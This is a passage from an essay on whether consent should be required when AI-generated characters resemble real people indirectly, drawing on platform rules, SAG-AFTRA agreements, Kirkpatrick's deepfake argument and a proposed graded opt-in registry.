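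Most invented characters with rare details match no real person, so such details alone are a poor reason to refuse. A model that refused every specific character would fail novelists. Blurring details can change a text's meaning. In a study by Staab and colleagues, 50 people rated how well rewritten texts kept their original meaning, and the score fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. If an operator blurred every character until it could not possibly point to a real person, the characters would become archetypes, with the stereotypes that come with them.

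### What character sites forbid

Sites that host user-made characters have rules on real people. According to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, an entry in a database of platform terms, Character.AI prohibits characters that impersonate real people without their permission, whether or not they are public figures. Cantina has a similar rule, and its *Community Guidelines and Policies* also make creators responsible for a character's name, description, picture and prompts.

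Neither rule clearly covers a character that only hints at a real person. A character with an invented name that never claims to be the woman in Ormsquay may not "impersonate" her in the ordinary sense. Under another of Character.AI's guidelines, which ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, users must not "create content that poses privacy or security risks to any person". A character that gives a real woman's town, job and habits could fall under that rule even without her name, though the rule doesn't mention fictional characters.

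A platform may rely on names to enforce a rule that also covers renamed characters. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* reports that when the company removed a group of characters from films and books, most of those with the exact names disappeared, but "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady" survived. Those characters are fictional, so the episode doesn't show how the company handles real people. But a filter that misses "Harold Putter" would also miss a character based on a real baker but given an invented name.

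JanitorAI, a third site of this kind, explicitly covers indirect likeness in its rules. Its *Harassment* policy bans characters "clearly modeled after a real private individual in a recognizable way". Changing the name slightly, giving the character a completely different appearance, calling it fictional or adding a disclaimer doesn't help if people can still identify the person. The policy permits depictions of widely recognized celebrities but treats influencers and streamers as private individuals. Under the right of publicity, by contrast, the best-known people usually have the strongest claims.

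JanitorAI's wording would probably cover a rower whom a user had written from the woman's interviews, since a retired rower with a bakery is not a widely recognized celebrity. It would probably not cover a chance match, because "modeled after" implies a source. The policy doesn't say who has to recognize the person, and the site's moderators are unlikely to recognize a baker from Ormsquay. Unless something like the second model's question flagged the character first, enforcement would depend on the woman or one of her customers finding it and complaining.

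## Whether consent should cover indirect likeness

A platform that relies on complaints acts only after a character has reached the public. A consent rule would make the maker ask beforehand, but it would have to specify which characters it covers. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the companies that employ its members have bargained over this in unusual detail. Their contracts would not help the woman in Ormsquay, because they bind only the producers who sign them and protect only performers. But each contract sets a different limit on which characters require consent.

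### The 2023 film and television terms

SAG-AFTRA's film and television agreement ran from 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026, according to the union's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023). The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use* describes the agreement's two kinds of digital replica. A producer makes an employment-based replica with the performer's participation during a job, for example by scanning her. An independently created replica shows a recognizable performer whom the producer has not hired for the film. Producers generally need the performer's consent to use either kind.

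A synthetic performer, under the same agreement, gives the clear impression of being a human actor but isn't recognizable as any identifiable one, and no human supplies the voice. A producer who uses one in a human role must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. There is usually no individual to ask, but the agreement makes an exception for borrowed facial features. Law Insider's *Common use of Use of Synthetic Performers Created Through Generative Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the clause. The producer needs an actor's consent if all of these conditions hold:

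1. The producer intends the character to have a principal facial feature (eyes, nose, mouth or ears) that is recognizable as that actor's.
2. The finished character has that feature.
3. The prompt included both the actor's name and the feature.

If a composite character has one actor's eyes and another's mouth, the clause requires both actors to consent, but only if people can still recognize each actor's contribution. If a producer uses an actor's features without asking, the actor can win money in arbitration but cannot have the character removed.

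A producer can avoid the third condition by describing the actor instead of naming her. "The eyes of the actress who voiced the operating system in *Her*" contains no name but fits only Scarlett Johansson. Uploading her photograph might also avoid the condition. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a bulletin for members, partly closes this gap by classing any character "created to resemble an actual performer" as a digital replica. That protects an actor if a producer imitates her whole face, but probably not if the producer copies only her eyes.

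The agreement also has no category for a generated character who resembles a real person by accident. Read literally, both definitions depend on what the producer intends. If a generated actress resembled Briony Monroe by chance, she would not be Monroe's replica, because nobody meant to evoke Monroe. She would not be a synthetic performer either, because people would recognize her as Monroe.

### Business records and "objectively identifiable" voices

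A recognition test works poorly for voice actors because they often perform in voices that sound nothing like their own. The union's 2023 television animation agreement therefore changed the test. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2024) summary, a replica made from an actor's own recording sessions counts as hers, however it sounds, if contracts or other business records show that her voice was used. An independently created replica counts if it sounds like the character she plays. A producer who types performers' names into a generator to make a synthetic voice must get consent from everyone named, with no facial-feature condition.

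The union wanted the same records test for video games, and proposed to cover any replica "readily identifiable as or attributable to" a performer through such records, according to its March 2025 bargaining chart (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The employers proposed to cover only replicas "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. The union objected that its members mostly play characters nobody would identify as them, and that blending might take a performer out of the contract. Blending is especially common for movement, since game companies often combine several people's recorded motion in one character.

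SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) shows that the union had given way by 2 May. Members approved the agreement in July with 95% in favour, ending a strike of nearly a year, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The agreement runs until October 2028.

The agreement doesn't define "objectively identifiable". The law firm Davis+Gilbert concludes in *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) that a character made from a performer's likeness appears to be exempt if the result is not identifiable as her, and it expects disputes over when a character is identifiable. An arbitrator could use voice-comparison software, survey players or just listen. These methods can conflict, as software and public opinion did over the ChatGPT voice Sky.

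The agreement also limits who can object to an independently created replica. Davis+Gilbert explain that the performer must have worked under one of the union's contracts in the last three years, and that the company must have used either her name in a prompt or her past performances outside the game agreement. This part of the contract therefore excludes an actor who retired four years ago and a celebrity who has never acted. In its May chart, the union warned that the employers' draft gave no protection when someone typed a character's name instead of the actor's. It also warned that the draft covered only the voice and face, not recognizable movement or facial acting, so a game could copy a performer's distinctive walk without her consent.

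Performers can find out whether a game used their digital replica more easily under the SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement than under most laws. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a digital replica and how it calculated the performers' pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. But the company initially decides which characters count as replicas, so it may leave a disputed one out of the report.

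### "Significant additional value" in 2026

The current film and television agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its AI terms, which still define a "synthetic" (previously "synthetic performer") as a character that isn't recognizable as an identifiable performer. Producers state that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. If producers break their commitments, the union can seek damages greater than the wage a human actor would have earned.

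The agreement does not define "significant additional value," according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Observers had expected the union to propose a "Tilly Tax," named after Tilly Norwood, under which producers would pay what a human actor would have earned into a compensation fund. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the vague wording helps actors because studios take a risk when they can't predict an arbitrator's decision.

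The producer must also show that the synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. Crabtree-Ireland sees little difference in what the two can do, so a producer who needs a dangerous stunt could usually use the replica of an actor who has agreed and is earning money from it. Using an independently created replica now requires consent and payment of at least the daily minimum wage. The recognition test gives producers an incentive to avoid both by altering the face until nobody recognizes it, and the value requirement partly offsets that incentive.

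These terms protect actors as a group but do nothing for an individual actor whom a synthetic performer happens to resemble. If her colleagues recognize her in it, she can argue that it is a replica, but the 2023 definitions left the question of intent open. If nobody recognizes her, the union bargains over the role and she has no say.

### Authority over one's own image

The contracts treat consent mainly as a matter of work and pay. A broader argument is that people should control the use of their image even when no money, harm or deception is involved. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) develops this argument through a series of cases.

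In a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, a man uses a woman's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake, and the technology guarantees that nobody else will ever learn of it. She suffers no harm, but Kirkpatrick holds that the man has wronged her. In another case, someone hires a body double to re-enact, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor really performed, and puts the actor's face on the double. The copy shows only what happened and reveals nothing new, yet the actor still seems to have a complaint.

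Kirkpatrick explains the complaint by comparing it with a forged cheque. Suppose a debtor owes £50 and intends to pay. The creditor steals the debtor's chequebook, forges a cheque for £50 and cashes it. The right person has received the right amount, but the creditor has usurped the debtor's authority to make the payment. In the same way, a deepfake takes away a person's authority over what she appears to do. Labelling the video as fake doesn't restore that authority, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

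The argument depends on readers sharing the intuition about the secret deepfake. Kirkpatrick acknowledges that some do not, and offers the account to those who do. The account is also limited in scope, since Kirkpatrick denies that people have a general right to prevent others from resembling or referring to them. On this view, bringing a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger wrongs nobody, and neither does painting a celebrity in oils or caricaturing a politician. Kirkpatrick calls these cases depiction, because a person interprets the subject through their own skill. A deepfake is simulation, because software processes the subject's biometric data (measurements of the face or voice) as raw material.

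On this account, an actress would have a claim if a studio built a character from her photographs, but not if the character resembled her by chance. The woman in Ormsquay would have no claim against a text character, since the app uses neither her face nor her voice. Yet Kirkpatrick's reason for the right, that people should be the only source of the acts others attribute to them, extends further than the right. If the woman's neighbours believe that the rower speaks for her, they attribute to her advice she never gave. The excuse for depiction also fits the rower poorly. If a language model assembled the character from her interviews, nobody at the company interpreted her.

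Extending the right to her way of talking would create a new difficulty. A general model has learned from millions of people, and if using someone's words as raw material were enough to require consent, the operator would have to ask all of them. The wrong Kirkpatrick describes also involves an output that is presented as a particular person's performance. If that is essential, a rule should require consent only when the person is used as a source and the result is recognizable as them.

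### Names that are easy to leave out

The practical argument for a wider consent requirement is that narrower rules are easy to evade. The name is the easiest identifying cue for a maker to leave out. If consent were required only when a name is used, the rule would restrain people who prompt carelessly more than people who set out to copy someone.

Private people also have less protection than performers once the harm has occurred. A famous actress has a union, a lawyer and a likeness with an established market value, and the public may believe her denial. If the woman in Ormsquay loses customers over the rower's invented theft, a correction will not reach everyone who heard the story. Asking her beforehand, or altering the character, would have prevented the damage with little effort from the operator.

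Opponents can answer that if changing the town solves the problem, the law should require makers to change the town, which they can do without asking anyone for consent. This argument is persuasive for the rower, whose town is incidental to the advice. It is weaker when the character is meant to resemble a particular person, as with a companion that a user has modelled on a former partner. Making the companion unrecognizable would defeat the user's purpose, so the maker has to choose between asking for consent and giving up the character.

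### Drawing characters from life

Novelists have long based characters on people they know, and few have asked permission. Two philosophers who also write fiction, Felicia Ackerman in *Imaginary Gardens and Real Toads* (1991) and Claudia Mills in *Appropriating Others' Stories* (2000), have examined whether novelists should. One argument for leaving writers free is that nobody's life involves only one person. A woman who writes about her childhood has to write about her parents, and a rule requiring their consent would give them control over her story as well as theirs. The rule would also suppress some stories more than others, because a violent father would be more likely than a kind one to refuse to appear in his daughter's novel.

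Supporters of consent can reply that a novelist chooses every sentence and can answer for it, while an advice app generates the rower's replies to a million users and may invent a prison term when someone asks about her past. The woman in Ormsquay also has no way to check what the character says, because she cannot read other people's conversations as she could read a novel.

The difference is real, but it doesn't neatly separate novels from AI. A user who writes a companion character to understand a failed marriage is doing much the same thing as a novelist, and novelists also use language models for drafts. A consent rule that applied whenever software helped produce a character would cover a lot of ordinary fiction. A better rule would depend on what the character does and who can encounter it. It would be looser for a fixed character in a story than for one that answers strangers in a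 real woman's manner.

### Look-alikes, vetoes and composites

Requiring consent for any recognizable voice could harm people who happen to sound like someone famous. The actress behind Sky would have needed Johansson's permission to sell what OpenAI says was her own voice. Supporters can meet this objection with an exception for makers who can show that a real person supplied the face or voice and agreed to its use. That would protect the actress. It would not cover a generated face with no human source, but no look-alike loses a livelihood when a company changes such a face. The company may lose what it spent on building an audience, but that is a weaker claim.

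Consent also fails as a remedy when a generated face matches thousands of strangers, because permission from one of them doesn't cover the others. An operator that asked the first person who complained would reward that person just for being first. The obvious fix is to require a link between the character and the person beyond resemblance, such as a reference photograph, a shared town or a catchphrase.

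It is hard to decide whose consent is enough for a composite. If each contributor independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, there is a 77% chance that all five cooks behind a fictional chef would agree. For the 100 retirees whom Grandpa Brian described, had they existed, the chance would be only 0.6%. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore block most large composites, including those in which nobody could recognize any contributor.

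If the maker of a character knows whose features it used, it can leave out anyone who refuses. A cook's refusal would then remove that cook's scar from a fictional chef without blocking the whole character. A writer with notes or a studio with a folder of photographs can do this. Someone using a general image generator can't, because they can't tell which people in the training data contributed to a face, and removing someone could mean training the model again.

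Collective bargaining is a substitute for individual consent when a character's features can't be traced to particular people. A union can negotiate over the use of a synthetic actress without anyone establishing whose features she has, and a compensation fund could pay performers without tracing their contributions. But a union represents only its members, and mainly on matters related to their work. It has no authority to act for strangers whose holiday photographs were also used to train the generator, and it can't decide whether a particular woman's face may appear in a sex scene.

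### Four possible triggers

A consent rule could apply when the maker used a person as a source, when the maker meant to refer to someone, when an audience recognizes someone, or when the character is likely to harm someone. The rower and a composite actress show how the results differ. In this example, the rower has her full brief, including the catchphrase, and nobody at the company has heard of the woman in Ormsquay. A studio made the actress for a film by blending photographs of five real performers in equal parts. It wanted a new face and used no names.

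| Trigger | The rower | The composite actress | What the trigger gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker used a person as a source | Consent due if the catchphrase came from the woman's interviews, but not if it is a coincidence | All five performers must consent | Covers borrowings that nobody could notice, and misses chance matches |
| The maker meant to refer to someone | No consent due | No consent due | Excuses makers who don't look into where details came from, and makes satirists ask their targets |
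| An audience recognizes someone | Consent due if the audience is Ormsquay, but probably not if it is the public | Friends may recognize a performer, but the public probably won't | Gives chance look-alikes a veto, and the maker may not know before release |
| Harm is likely | Not due for baking advice, but due once she confesses to theft | Not due for an ordinary part, but due for a sex scene in which someone could recognize a performer | Allows harmless copying without asking, and leaves the maker to judge the risk |

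The source trigger comes closest to Kirkpatrick's reasoning, and the animation agreement shows that this trigger can work when a company keeps records. Without records, the person who objects has to prove what went into a model she can't inspect. The operator may not know either, and a rule that excuses ignorance gives operators a reason not to find out.

A studio can more easily deny that it intended to depict someone than that it used a particular source. If it prompts for "a young Scottish actress with that haunted look," it may or may not have Monroe in mind, and the prompt alone won't settle it. If intention alone triggered the consent requirement, the rule would also cover satire, where consent makes least sense. A satirist always means to refer to the politician, which is why the union contracts exempt satire and parody.

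Recognition has the advantage that outsiders can test it without access to the studio's files. The actress's friends could look at her face among other generated faces and name anyone they recognize. The result would still depend on which friends the testers choose and what those friends have already heard about the dispute. Judging by the experiments on blended faces, friends might well recognize performers who each make up a fifth of the blend.

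Harm is the best reason to be strict, but harm alone seldom shows who a character depicts. An invented theft harms the woman in Ormsquay only if someone thinks the rower is her. A rule triggered by harm therefore has to test for recognition, even if the test isn't written into it. Such a rule would also leave the actor in the forged performance without a remedy, because the copy caused no measurable loss.

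Most existing rules depend on more than one factor. The 2023 film clause requires intention, recognition and a name in the prompt, and the NO FAKES bill generally requires recognition and knowledge. Germany's *Esra* scale weighs recognition against the intimacy of the portrayal.

For the two test cases, the best rule combines source and recognition, so the maker would need consent if it drew on a person and a stated audience could recognize her in the result. The studio would have to ask the five performers or blend their faces further until their friends no longer recognized them. Asking is practical because the studio has the photographs and knows whose they are. The operator would need the woman's consent if its staff had worked from her interviews, but not if the match was a coincidence.

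Whose recognition counts could then depend on the potential harm. For a character who gives baking advice, consent might be required only if the general public would recognize the person, while for a sexual or criminal character, recognition by a few acquaintances should be enough. Satire and other commentary would need an exception, because their targets are recognizable on purpose and would often refuse consent.

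This combination still works poorly when details come from the training data without anyone at the company knowing. The woman is a source, but the operator cannot ask someone it has never heard of, so requiring consent in advance would be pointless. Requiring nothing, however, would reward the operator for using a model whose contents it doesn't know. The sensible course is to treat such a match like a coincidence until somebody points it out, and then to require a change.

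### Changing details and labelling

A duty to change a character after a complaint doesn't depend on proving where the details came from. The woman in Ormsquay would only have to show that the rower fits her and that people recognize her. The operator could then replace the town, the bakery and the catchphrase without admitting that it had copied anyone. When the change takes little work, the operator has no reason to investigate whether the complaint is justified.

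The work needed to change a character varies widely. Rewriting a brief takes minutes, but changing the lead in a finished film could mean generating every scene again. Users of a companion app may also be attached to the character's face. A fair rule would require a small change after any credible complaint, and a large one only when the character has a link to the person beyond resemblance or the portrayal is harmful. The main weakness of relying on complaints is that the person has to find the character first, and private people have little chance of finding one that talks to users individually.

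Labelling the character as fictional works better when the resemblance is a coincidence than when it is copied. The label discourages false beliefs about the woman in Ormsquay, but if the operator built the rower from her interviews, she also objects to the copying, which the label doesn't address.

### Graded opt-in

Both sides tend to treat consent as a single yes or no. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose something more flexible for creative work. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company also owns record labels. Under their scheme, people state in advance which uses of their work, voice or style they allow, and software checks each request against those conditions before generating anything. The steps are:

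1. One AI agent reads the user's request and picks out references to particular people or works.
2. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, a database of conditions that people have set.
3. If the request meets every condition, the system generates the result and logs it, so that the person gets credit and can receive payment.
4. If it doesn't, the system refuses and suggests a request that would be allowed.

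Anyone who is not in the registry is treated as not having consented. People can change or withdraw their consent, limit it to a set period, and see how often the system has looked them up.

Hutiri and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the musician Grimes, who has allowed people to use an AI version of her voice. A user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The registry includes her permission to use the voice with a user's original material, but no permission to use it to transform someone else's song. The song isn't in the registry either. The system refuses the request, though the user could upload a song of their own.

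Graded consent would be less all-or-nothing. An actress could allow a composite to use her eyes but not her whole face, or allow comedy but not sex scenes. Unanimous consent would also be easier to get, because the system could build composites using only people who had already agreed to blending. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that contributors' conditions may conflict and that nobody has settled who should run the registry. They also expect famous artists to benefit most, because users ask for them by name.

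The scheme is weakest for indirect likeness, because its check begins with the request. Hutiri and colleagues distinguish specific references, such as Studio Ghibli, from generic ones, such as anime, and note that no one can consent for a whole genre. The brief for a gruff retired athlete is generic, but the model may still write a real woman's catchphrase into the character's lines. An agent might recognize "the operating system in *Her*" as a reference to Johansson, but the athlete brief contains no reference to the rower, so the system could detect her likeness only by also checking what the model had written.

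Checking the output would help protect people whom a second model can identify. To recognize people known only locally, the registry would need their towns, jobs and habits of speech, and few private people would want to hand over that information to stay out of an app. The rule that everyone is opted out by default nominally covers the woman in Ormsquay already, but the software can apply it only if it can detect that the rower resembles her.
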